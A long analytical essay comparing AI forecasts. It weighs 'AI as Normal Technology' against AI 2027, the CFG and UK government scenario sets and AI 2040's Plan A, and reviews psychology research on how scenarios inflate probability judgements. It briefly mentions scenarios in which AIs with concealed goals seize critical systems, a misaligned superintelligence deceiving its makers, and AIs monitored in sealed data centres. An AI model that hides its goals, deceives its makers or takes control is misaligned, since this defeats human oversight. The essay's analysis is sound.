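The milestones in AI 2027 between automated coding and superintelligence all describe what AI can do inside one company. Kapoor and Narayanan put everything of that kind into a single stage and add three more for what happens outside. On their account, the date at which AI transforms the economy is roughly a sum:

date of impact = date of capability + time to build products + time to adopt them + time to adapt

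Suppose the three delays are 3, 7 and 20 years. An ability that arrives in 2030 then transforms the economy in 2060, and one that arrives in 2027 does so in 2057. Three years hardly matter on this scale, so someone who expects such delays has little reason to worry about the latest model. But if better AI cut all three delays to a tenth of their length, an ability that arrived in 2030 would transform the economy by 2033. The two sides therefore need to settle whether the later delays shrink as AI improves, which they can't do by choosing a list of stages.

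Adding up delays can mislead much as multiplying probabilities can. Someone who imagines each delay separately may forget that one cause, such as very capable AI, could shorten all of them. The stages may also overlap. If each stage in the example starts when the previous one is half finished, the total falls from 30 years to 25. Kapoor and Narayanan describe innovation and diffusion as a feedback loop, so they should expect some overlap.

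When a scenario leaves out a stage, that stage can seem to happen automatically. In AI 2027's racing ending, the American government deploys AI throughout the military and the civil service because it fears falling behind China. Kapoor and Narayanan would divide this into building products, testing them, retraining staff and changing rules, and would expect delays at each step. Wars and arms races have made governments move faster than usual, but a reader of the story could easily miss how many steps have to succeed.

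AI research is an unusual case because the company that builds a better coding AI is also its first user. It doesn't have to find customers or persuade a hospital to trust the product, so the later stages might take it weeks. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI can't remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. They argue that to go beyond what people already know, it will often need experiments on people or organizations, such as drug trials, and that societies won't allow those to expand quickly. This is convincing for medicine and economic policy, but much less so for algorithms, which researchers can test on a computer. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI 2027 team at the AI Futures Project, rejects both strict speed limits on AI progress and the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly.

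The later stages also offer little protection against misuse. A criminal who uses AI to break into computers doesn't have to wait for any institution to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged this in May 2026, in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the labour market but not of the risks. They rely on a separate argument about misuse, that society can strengthen its defences. People worried about hacking should therefore watch what AI can do, rather than waiting to see how employers use it, as people worried about jobs can.

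### Disagreements that better definitions would settle, and ones they would not

Sarma and colleagues use three stages to identify which forecasts conflict. The first is capability, when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when widely used products include that ability. The third is societal transformation, when the ability measurably affects things such as productivity, jobs or national security. They give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both could be right, because AI researchers usually forecast capability and economists usually forecast transformation.

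Confusing the stages can lead to bad advice. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better within five years. His advice depended on how hospitals would use AI, but his prediction covered only what AI could do. Narayanan shows that radiology is projected to grow for decades, and says this doesn't seem to be because radiologists still beat AI at any particular task.

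Forecasters also disagree when they have agreed on which event they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts thought it 81% likely that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter thought it 30% likely. That event is very clearly defined, and its date does not depend on how fast businesses adopt AI.

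At a workshop in July 2025, some people from the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology sides spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and failed to find any. Kapoor and Narayanan then wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025), with three members of the AI 2027 team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper, including learning and adapting to new situations. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, with industries handing over tasks gradually. They also agree that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all.

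Even with an agreed definition, the two groups expect very different dates. The three AI 2027 writers gave medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect it any time soon, and think people will outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least 50 years. They believe no laboratory can build strong AGI just by scaling up its models, because the system would have to learn from real use, which is slow. The AI 2027 writers think a company could get there by automating its own research. Being more precise about adoption wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about capability.

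### What would count against the account

Kapoor and Narayanan say they are describing the "median outcome", but they give no probabilities. Some of their predictions can still be scored, at least roughly. They predict that AI will continue to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, and that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

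The election prediction is the most specific, but for a fair test, Kapoor and Narayanan would have to say in advance which tools the human forecasters may use. They expect AI to improve human forecasters, and a team that may use the best AI can always copy its answer, so the AI could match the team but never beat it by much.

According to the joint statement, if strong AGI arrives and people deploy it within a decade, the normal-technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". But Kapoor and Narayanan have written that people might not know whether AGI had been built, even afterwards, and they consider a slow route to it compatible with their view. Critics could therefore show that the view had failed only if the change were both fast and obvious.

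The later stages can explain almost any delay. If AI passes a professional exam but has little effect on the profession, the explanation may be that the exam didn't measure the job or that the product isn't reliable enough. Once those problems are solved, the explanation may be that people haven't learned to use the product or that their companies haven't reorganized. Each explanation has been correct for some technology, and together they were correct for electricity. They become excuses only if someone offers them after the fact without having said how long the delay should last. AI 2027 similarly avoids being proved wrong when it slows its story to match events.

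The central claim in Kapoor and Narayanan's guide is causal. They argue that AI affects society only through a long chain of steps at which people can intervene, which they admit sounds "almost tautological" to readers who already agree. They therefore don't count a disappointing model as evidence for their view or a breakthrough as evidence against it. When the AI 2027 team pressed them to describe 2035 or 2045, they replied that such scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. Their account is also partly advice, because they think the future depends heavily on what people choose.

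"AI as Normal Technology" is right that a breakthrough in a laboratory doesn't contradict a prediction about adoption. But the prediction must then be tested against adoption itself, and the paper should specify how much adoption would count against it. Narayanan's table already names suitable measures. For example, the paper could count its prediction as wrong if AI accounted for half of all work hours by the end of 2030. Starting from 2% in August 2024, AI's share would have to double about every 16 months. A threshold like this would make the prediction much easier to score without requiring a scenario for 2035.

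Kapoor and Narayanan have a reason to distrust precise forecasting questions. Forecasting sites need events that anyone can verify, so they tend to choose narrow ones. One site defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science, and its forecasters gave a 95% chance of reaching it by 2040. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that such exam results would be weak evidence of whether AI could replace professionals. Their objection to exam scores is fair, but it doesn't apply to measures of how much people use AI at work.

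### The evidence of 2026

The joint statement predicted that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That prediction is already in doubt, because AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in September 2026. The signatories could reply that people chose the problem, or that mathematics needs no experiments, but few readers in November 2025 would have expected this to happen within a year. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument does allow for rapid progress in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof and a failed attempt harms nobody.

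Coding has most of the same advantages. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, found that the prompt was thousands of lines long. Google had not released the code or checked whether the agents had copied one of the many student projects available online. Kapoor and his colleagues still accepted that there was "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. According to the joint statement six months earlier, AI would not be able to do this before strong AGI.

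Revenue is harder for Kapoor and Narayanan to dismiss, because it measures adoption. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were already earning more than superforecasters had expected for the end of the year, so customers are adopting AI faster than most forecasters expected. But the two companies' combined revenue, about $100 billion a year, is about a thousandth of world economic output, so it is too early to say that AI is spreading through the economy faster than electricity did.

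The wider economy looked ordinary in the spring of 2026. According to Thompson, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. Meanwhile, models were scoring well on GDPval's professional tasks. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted this gap between benchmarks and jobs. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI suggest a similar gap in research, where the company's models could reliably complete only tasks of about 16 minutes.

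Most of this evidence doesn't favour either side, because both expected AI to spread gradually before strong AGI. AI 2027 does describe turmoil in the job market for junior programmers by late 2026, so rising employment in exposed jobs counts slightly against it. The more important test is whether AI can take over AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed suggests that such self-improvement has become more likely. But the joint statement predicted that research would speed up "but not dramatically so" before strong AGI, and its signatories could disagree about whether a doubling is dramatic.

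In November 2025, the AI 2027 forecasters and Kapoor and Narayanan both thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, the AI 2027 forecasters thought there was about an even chance that something close to it would arrive before 2028. If it does, and businesses still take decades to reorganize around it, Kapoor and Narayanan will have underestimated what a laboratory can build but correctly predicted slow adoption.

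## Scenarios offered without a prediction: sets of alternatives and AI 2040

Kapoor and Narayanan declined to write a scenario for 2035. Many planners instead describe several futures, give none of them a probability, and ask governments to prepare for all of them. AI 2040, a later scenario from the AI 2027 team, describes what the team thinks ought to happen. None of these writers claims to know how the future will go, but they all make some forecasts.

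### Building a set of alternatives

In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five scenarios for policymakers making decisions about AI under deep uncertainty (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). The scenarios range from a plateau in AI's abilities to a rapid takeoff.

The Centre for Future Generations first listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI. It then cut these to nine that seemed fairly independent of one another, such as whether AI could speed up AI research at least threefold, and whether at least 20 countries had agreed to restrict the most powerful models. It dropped factors that matter mostly because they affect the nine, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and factors that mostly result from the nine, such as job losses.

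Treating each of the nine as a yes-or-no question gives 2⁹, or 512, possible futures. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it excluded every future with an arms race between the United States and China but no automated AI research, which removed 128 of the 512. The team grouped the rest into about ten stories, wrote each one year by year, and asked 20 outside experts for comments. In the first draft, the arms race led to open conflict. Some experts thought a long standoff was also possible, so the final version has both endings.

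A future discarded as inconsistent can't happen and one discarded as implausible is unlikely, but one discarded as irrelevant may be quite likely. The team left out the possibility that powerful open models cause no large-scale harm, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Anyone who treated the five scenarios as a fair sample of what might happen would therefore overestimate the danger from open models.

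The British government built its scenarios in a similar way. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains that the original 2023 set combined the extremes of five uncertainties into 32 possible futures. Analysts removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 update, the office treated job losses as a sixth uncertainty and added a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth, for balance.

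| Scenario for 2030 | What AI can do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption and few job losses |
| Open Frontier | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Open models nearly catch up, and misuse outpaces defences |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom, with people still involved in most tasks |
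| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Widespread job losses, with most profits going overseas |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race, and AIs with concealed goals gain control of critical systems |

### What a set claims without probabilities

Both teams chose not to give likelihoods, but they still claim that each scenario could happen. Anyone who offers a set of scenarios as a basis for planning also implies that the set covers the most important possibilities, and events can show that this implication is wrong.

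The British set covers a narrower range than it may seem to. Even in Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030, so the set excludes a future in which progress stopped in 2026. In the fastest scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. In November 2026, the AI 2027 forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would reach roughly that level before 2028. If they are right, there is about an even chance that AI will advance faster than in any of the five scenarios, which the government had published five months earlier.

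Readers can't fill in the missing probabilities by treating the scenarios as equally likely. That would put 40% on futures in which AI outperforms people at only a minority of tasks, just because the office wrote two scenarios of that kind and one about takeoff. The office also says that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will contain elements of each, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%.

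Sets of scenarios can also contain figures that people can check. The Centre for Future Generations estimated AI's score on RE-Bench in each of its scenarios. For the end of 2025, its takeoff scenario had a score of 1.21, while its plateau scenarios had scores of at most 1. The actual score was 1.13. This result made the plateau somewhat less likely and the faster scenarios somewhat more likely, though one benchmark can't settle which future is coming. Readers can draw that conclusion without knowing how likely the team thought each scenario was.

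### Preparing for a scenario without a forecast

Sarma and colleagues, at RAND, recommend that governments use forecasts to decide which scenarios to plan for rather than to search for the one best date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Officials should likewise look for AI scenarios that are plausible, that would matter a great deal, and that the government is unprepared for. Some measures, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems, are useful in nearly all of these scenarios. Others make sense only if AI advances quickly, and officials should say so openly and reconsider them as evidence arrives.

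The obvious objection is that nobody can choose which scenarios to prepare for without at least rough probabilities. An alien invasion would matter a great deal, and no government is prepared for one, but planners ignore the possibility because they think it extremely unlikely. Sarma and colleagues restrict their advice to plausible scenarios, which sets a minimum probability without saying what it is.

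The objection is right, but very rough probabilities are often enough. Suppose a contingency plan costs $100 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage if AI took over most AI research by 2028. The plan is worth having if the chance of that is above 1%, so officials who put it at 5% and officials who put it at 50% can agree to pay for the plan. They would need to settle their disagreement if the money covered only one of two plans, or if the measure were expensive, such as a ban on training larger models. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that people can use the threat of catastrophe to justify almost any spending, and that the harm from bad regulation is easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions it prevented.

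### The climate scenarios

Climate researchers had the same argument about emissions. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for the twenty-first century, called them equally valid, and gave none a probability. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the following year that officials needed to know how likely dangerous warming was, and would make up their own probabilities if experts didn't provide any. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, so nobody could assign them the kind of probabilities natural scientists use.

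The way people used a later pathway, RCP8.5, supports Schneider. Its developers designed it as a very high-emissions future, near the top of the range of published scenarios without climate policy. Many researchers and journalists nevertheless called it "business as usual", as if it were what would happen unless governments acted. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized that label in *Nature* in 2020, noting that the pathway required coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway the same year, arguing that it closely matched total emissions up to then and was still useful for planning until mid-century.

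An extreme pathway is useful for testing whether a sea wall is high enough, but it is a poor baseline for estimating what a policy will achieve, because almost any policy looks effective compared with the worst case. People could easily make the same mistake with AI by treating Take-Off, or the racing ending of AI 2027, as what will happen unless governments act.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI 2027 team published its next large scenario in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a normative scenario, a story of what should happen, and its main recommendation is an international deal to delay superintelligence. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, gives a fuller account of the stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*:

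- **2029.** The United States and China agree not to race. They track down existing AI chips, control the supply of new ones, and move them all to data centres that both sides can inspect. AI companies make their research public.
- **Early 2030s.** Companies in many countries build more capable AI, up to a ceiling that the two governments raise together.
- **Mid-2030s.** They pause when AIs are about as capable as the greatest human geniuses. Guards and other AIs watch these systems in sealed data centres, where they work on making AI safe and on most other problems.
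- **2040.** Once people are very confident that the AIs share their aims, they give them final control over such things as nuclear weapons. The AIs then begin an intelligence explosion.

The team had to choose a pace that was slow enough to be safe but fast enough to finish before the deal collapsed. Alexander points out that nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, while the 2015 deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Either country might also hide some chips, and better hardware and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment too small to find. These risks suggest finishing within a decade or two.

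The AI Futures Project calls the result "a recommendation, not a prediction" but also "plausible enough to aim for". The second phrase is a claim about the world, and it needs more support than a believable story. Whether the plan is worth aiming for depends on its chance of success and on what happens if it fails. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 70% if nobody attempts the plan and 20% if it succeeds, and an attempt has a 10% chance of success. If a failed attempt does no harm, trying lowers the overall risk to 65%. But if a failed attempt raises the risk to 76%, perhaps because it uses up trust that a more modest agreement would have needed, trying raises the overall risk slightly, to 70.4%.

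Kokotajlo does have a view on how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, and the host of a Lawfare podcast asked him why he had already changed his estimate. He told Axios' *First look* that it is good to recommend the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". That is a reasonable defence of publishing the plan, since a proposal that few people expect to succeed can still change what they are willing to consider. It is a weaker reason for a government to base its policy on the plan.

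### The forecasts inside the plan

In AI 2040, only the decision to adopt Plan A is a recommendation. The AI Futures Project says the effects described after that decision are predictions, so most of the story is a forecast conditional on adopting the plan. Other forecasts describe what happens without the plan.

| Forecast | Condition | When people could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years | The race continues | By 2036 |
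| Superintelligence arrives in 2030 | The two governments do not act decisively | 2030 |
| Inspectors find about 98.5% of existing AI chips | The two countries make the deal | Perhaps never, since nobody can count the chips they missed |
| A country would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion with its hidden chips | The deal holds and one side cheats | Only if someone cheats |
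| The world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s | Governments follow the plan | 2040 |

The year 2030 needs the same caution as the one in AI 2027's title. The team says it needed a definite timeline to write a definite story. It gives no probability for that year, and its forecasts have since moved earlier. In November the team thought AI would probably surpass the best human researchers in 2027. If so, a deal signed in 2029 would come about two years too late to serve its purpose in the story, where the two countries agree just before AI takes over AI research. The recommendation could still be right, but governments would have to carry it out much sooner, with less time to develop ways of inspecting each other's data centres.

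Growing 200-fold in ten years means growing by about 70% a year. The economics writer James Pethokoukis (2026) finds the economic argument weak and suggests, in *Superintelligence soon*, that one plainly absurd key premise is enough to dismiss a whole scenario. This goes too far, because an absurd premise undermines only the parts that depend on it. Inspectors could count chips just as well if the economy grew by 5% a year, but some of the politics depends on rapid growth. Alexander's case for the plan is that AI will produce a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone, including people who hate the idea of slowing down. If growth were ordinary, the two governments would have much less to offer the companies and countries they wanted to restrain.

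The plan's first step has already changed. Rodriguez and Cox, who interviewed Kokotajlo, report that he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing the United States would also slow China. He may have found a better plan, so the change isn't necessarily an admission of error, as it would be in a forecast. People should therefore judge the recommendation by whether it would work and is better than the alternatives, and score only the forecasts for accuracy.

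### Scenario scrutiny

The team wrote its recommendation as a story partly to test it. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* defines the test as trying to write a detailed, plausible scenario in which a proposed policy makes the world better. At each point the writer asks what happens next, and whether everyone involved is acting in their own interests.

The test can expose proposals that have little content. Someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AI may discover, when he tries to describe it, that he has no idea who would run the project. The test can also reveal missing steps. While drafting AI 2040, the team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could do all coding. They then realized that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash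 programme to the scenario to develop it, and gave this work a higher priority in their recommendations. Someone arguing for a treaty in the abstract could easily have missed the problem.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid. A client should reject a builder who has no blueprint, but shouldn't hire a builder just for having one. A writer can make nearly any policy succeed by adding helpful events, and a scenario follows only one path, so it can't show how often the policy would fail on the others. The project suggests asking how far the writer had to depart from the expected course of events before the policy made a difference. That is a sensible question, but answering it takes a rough judgement of probability that the scenario doesn't supply.

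By the project's own standard, a proposal is too optimistic if an important participant ignores its incentives for no apparent reason. AI 2040 applies this test much more strictly to China than to the United States. According to Alexander, the writers took care to give China believable reasons to agree. It shares some of the same fears, and since it is losing the race, an enforced tie would suit it. But they stipulated that America would make only good choices. Semafor's *View* said the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside politics and greed.

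The plan in AI 2040 is advice to the United States, which partly justifies a story in which the United States follows it. But the deal has to last from 2029 to 2040, which covers three presidential terms, and it needs the cooperation of Congress and of companies that would lose their secrets. One reader of the announcement asked why the government in the story doesn't just take over the AI companies, which the reader thought would be popular and legally possible. To test the plan properly, the writers would have to give American politicians the same ordinary motives as Chinese ones and see how far the plan gets.

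Another reader objected that some leaders don't act in their country's interests at all, and gave American tariffs as an example. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that a plan may rely on a leader acting against his incentives if its writer argues that the leader will do so. This is fair, but it means the test depends on good political judgement, which writing in more detail doesn't provide.

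Detailed plans also face an unfair comparison. Larsen (2026) notes in *Plan A* that nobody has publicly worked through the rival proposals in nearly as much depth. Critics can therefore list dozens of doubtful steps in AI 2040 and none in a two-page proposal that may depend on just as many. Larsen wants people to write competing scenarios, including some for rival plans, which would make the comparison fairer. This would work best if each plan's supporters wrote the story and its opponents chose the setbacks.

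### Forecasts that change what they predict

Published forecasts can influence the events they describe, an effect called reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues give Moore's law as an example. It began as an observation about how fast chips were improving, but companies came to believe that any firm that fell behind that pace would lose to its rivals. The American semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for joint planning, so the forecast helped bring about the progress it predicted.

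A warning can help prevent the disaster it predicts. Suppose a forecaster thinks a disaster is 60% likely if nobody responds. She also sees an even chance that her warning will lead governments to act, which would cut the risk to 10%. The overall risk is then 35%. If she publishes only the 60% and no disaster follows, people may call her an alarmist, even though her warning may have prevented it. She can protect herself by also publishing the 35% and saying what response she has in mind. AI 2040's own forecast that companies will build smarter-than-human AI within ten years has this problem. It would not come true if governments followed the plan on schedule, because there would then be no superintelligence until 2040.

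A story about a race might also encourage one. AI 2027 warns against racing and could make some readers more cautious, but its writers can't control which lesson people take from it. An official could ignore the ending, remember that in the story China was only a few months behind and stole an American model, and conclude that the United States should move faster and keep more secrets.

Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027. tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian article that draws on the Washington Post, adds that Vance said it seriously worried him. Neither report links his reading to any decision, and it isn't known whether it made him more inclined to slow AI down or to beat China. In July 2026 Axios wrote that the Trump administration had just come round to the idea of AI safety. AI 2027 may have contributed,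 but by then an AI model had also found thousands of security flaws on its own, which would have worried officials whether or not they had read any scenario.

Kokotajlo expects a president to panic about AI one day, and hopes that ideas like Plan A will be part of the public debate by then. If that happens, the plan's influence may be easier to trace, because a deal with inspected data centres and a shared ceiling on AI's abilities would be distinctive.

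AI 2027's influence on other forecasters is easier to document. The Centre for Future Generations used its projections of computing power as a benchmark for its own five scenarios, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts who commented on the drafts. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who forecast AI often belong to the same social networks and can make the same mistakes. AI 2027 and the Centre's scenarios do not provide two independent estimates of how fast computing power will grow.

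## How detailed stories affect probability judgements

Most readers of AI 2027, including Vice President JD Vance, encountered its forecasts as a story. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how stories and explanations affect people's estimates of probability. They usually find that a believable cause makes an outcome seem more likely, sometimes more likely than the rules of probability allow.

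### The invasion of Poland

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman surveyed 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the superpowers would completely suspend relations, both in that year. In the results, published in 1983, the average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

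These averages are inconsistent. Every future that contains both events also contains the suspension, so the combination can't be more likely than the suspension. It should be much less likely, since the superpowers could have broken off relations for other reasons. If other reasons accounted for half the probability of a suspension, an estimate of 0.47% for both events would imply 0.94% for the suspension, nearly seven times the forecasters' average.

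The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. Nobody in Istanbul contradicted themselves, because nobody answered both questions. But people usually encounter scenarios in the same way. Someone reading a story about a war seldom also sees a question about the outcome alone, so the inconsistency is easy to miss.

Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern among 245 students in British Columbia. The students put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2%, and the chance of such a flood caused by an earthquake in California at 3.1%. In Istanbul, the forecasters gave 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. The gap was smaller than for Poland, perhaps because anyone who imagines such a fall already thinks of high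 prices. An added cause seems to raise estimates most when it is believable but the reader had not thought of it.

Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students ranked, by likelihood, the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman convicted of smuggling. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did, although this wording excludes killings in revenge or self-defence.

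Another experiment separated the effect of a causal link from the effect of extra detail. Students read about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question combined one man's heart attack with a different man's age, the share making this error fell to 29%. Being over 55 and having had a heart attack were each as common as before, but one man's age did not help to explain another man's heart attack.

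Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the probability that both will happen, and that the first probability, which is higher, raises their estimate of the second. For example, a reader of AI 2027 may find it believable that a misaligned superintelligence would deceive its makers, and forget to multiply by the chance that anyone builds one.

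They also warn that scenarios make an outcome reached through a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome with many unlikely causes. A plan with ten likely steps can be as likely to fail as to succeed, but its success makes a coherent story, while its failure could come from any of ten separate accidents. This bias could make the eleven-year deal in AI 2040 seem more likely to last than it is.

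### Imagining and explaining an outcome

Imagining an outcome can make people think it is more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment with 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election. Students who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than students who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better season record. In both experiments, asking students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it did not increase the effect.

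Explaining why an event might happen can also make it seem more likely. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an early study in which people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. The participants knew the event was hypothetical, but still came to think it more likely. In one study, the effect of explaining a theory was still present a week later. Hirt and Markman also report that a 1982 study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter showed that such tasks can change people's later behaviour.

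*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler 1991) reviews research in which people became more confident in a possibility after explaining or imagining it. It proposes that people doing these tasks temporarily assume the possibility is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. They neglect the alternatives, and they search for and interpret evidence in ways that suit the assumption. On this view, any task that makes people treat a possibility as true will raise their confidence in it. Reading a staged scenario is probably such a task, since readers have to accept each stage for the sake of the story before they can follow the next.

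Hirt and Markman measured the effect in an experiment with 307 students. Each student read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, including their answers to a test of risk preference. Both firefighters gave two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the evidence showed no relationship between taking risks and success. Most of the students then explained in writing why there might be a positive relationship, a negative one or none, and some also explained a second possibility. Finally, all the students estimated the real relationship.

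| Relationship the students explained | Average rating (1 to 13, with 7 for no relationship) | Average estimate of the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None of them (control group) | 8.2 | 0.32 |
| Positive only | 10.1 | 0.65 |
| No relationship only | 8.1 | 0.29 |
| Negative only | 5.9 | −0.17 |
| Any two of the three | 8.2 to 8.9 | 0.26 to 0.33 |

Some students inferred a fairly strong positive correlation and others a weak negative one from identical evidence. The gap between the ratings in the "positive only" and "no relationship only" rows is about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Yet students who had explained only one relationship were about as confident in their estimates as everyone else, so they could not tell from their confidence that their estimates were skewed.

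Explaining a second relationship removed the bias, even when the second was not the opposite of the first. Students who had explained two relationships also gave reasons involving the third, which suggests that the second explanation had led them to consider other possibilities. In a later experiment, Hirt and Markman found that how well this method works depends on how plausible people find the alternative.

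The two endings of AI 2027 may help readers judge how the story might end. But superintelligence arrives quickly in both, so neither gives readers an alternative to a fast takeoff. Readers would also need an equally believable account in which progress slows, and the plateau scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations come close to providing one.

The experiment probably overstates how much a published scenario changes its readers' beliefs. The students had no strong views about firefighters, the evidence was deliberately ambiguous, and they had to invent the explanation themselves. Someone who has followed AI for years has more knowledge to weigh against a story. Still, explanations supplied by others can also sway people. Tešić and Hahn write that research has consistently shown that providing an explanation for an event increases confidence in it.

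### Tetlock's scenario exercises

If one explanation misleads people and a second corrects them, experts might benefit from considering many. Consultants make roughly this promise when they sell scenario exercises to businesses. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the idea on political experts and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

The economist Bryan Caplan recounts on Econlib (2006) that Tetlock had experts imagine various ways Canada might break up and various futures for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one outcome must happen. Afterwards, the experts rated nearly every outcome more likely, including ones that did not happen, and their probabilities for Canada added up to 158% on average.

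Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big theory, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes are generally the better forecasters, but imagining scenarios affected their judgements more. LeCompte adds, in the chapter-by-chapter review *Expert Political Judgment*, that the exercise affected specialists more than people judging a subject outside their field, and that imagining change had more effect than imagining that things stay the same. More detail made the error worse. Foxes who specialised in the topic did worst, perhaps because they knew enough to make each path believable and were too open-minded to dismiss any. Hedgehogs avoided much of this error by dismissing possibilities that did not fit their theories.

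When experts saw that their probabilities added up to more than 100%, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had reached during the exercise. Suppose an expert starts by giving Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up. After imagining several kinds of break-up, she gives them a combined probability of 80% and gives staying together 78%. If she scales these down to add up to 100%, a break-up becomes 51% likely. Her probabilities are now consistent, but the exercise has raised her estimate of a break-up to two and a half times its original value without giving her any new information about Canada.

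LeCompte describes the evidence that such exercises reduce accuracy as limited, and two topics are too few to settle the matter. The inflated totals are much firmer evidence, because a total probability of 158% is wrong whatever happens. They should worry readers of AI scenarios, because these scenarios are mostly about change and specialists are the most likely to study them closely.

### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

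A few years later Tetlock helped run a larger test, in which scenario training made forecasters more accurate. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues describe the contest, sponsored by the American intelligence agencies' research arm, in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014). In the first year, from September 2011 to April 2012, they randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The forecasters then gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012, and could update them until each question closed.

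In scenario training, people learned to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. In probability training, they learned to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from several sources and avoid overconfidence. The researchers also varied whether people worked alone, worked alone but saw how others had answered, or worked in teams.

The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better. Mellers and colleagues add the squared errors for an event happening and not happening, so always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions gives a score of 0.50. Each figure is a simple average of the scores they report for forecasts made in a question's first week, middle two weeks and last week.

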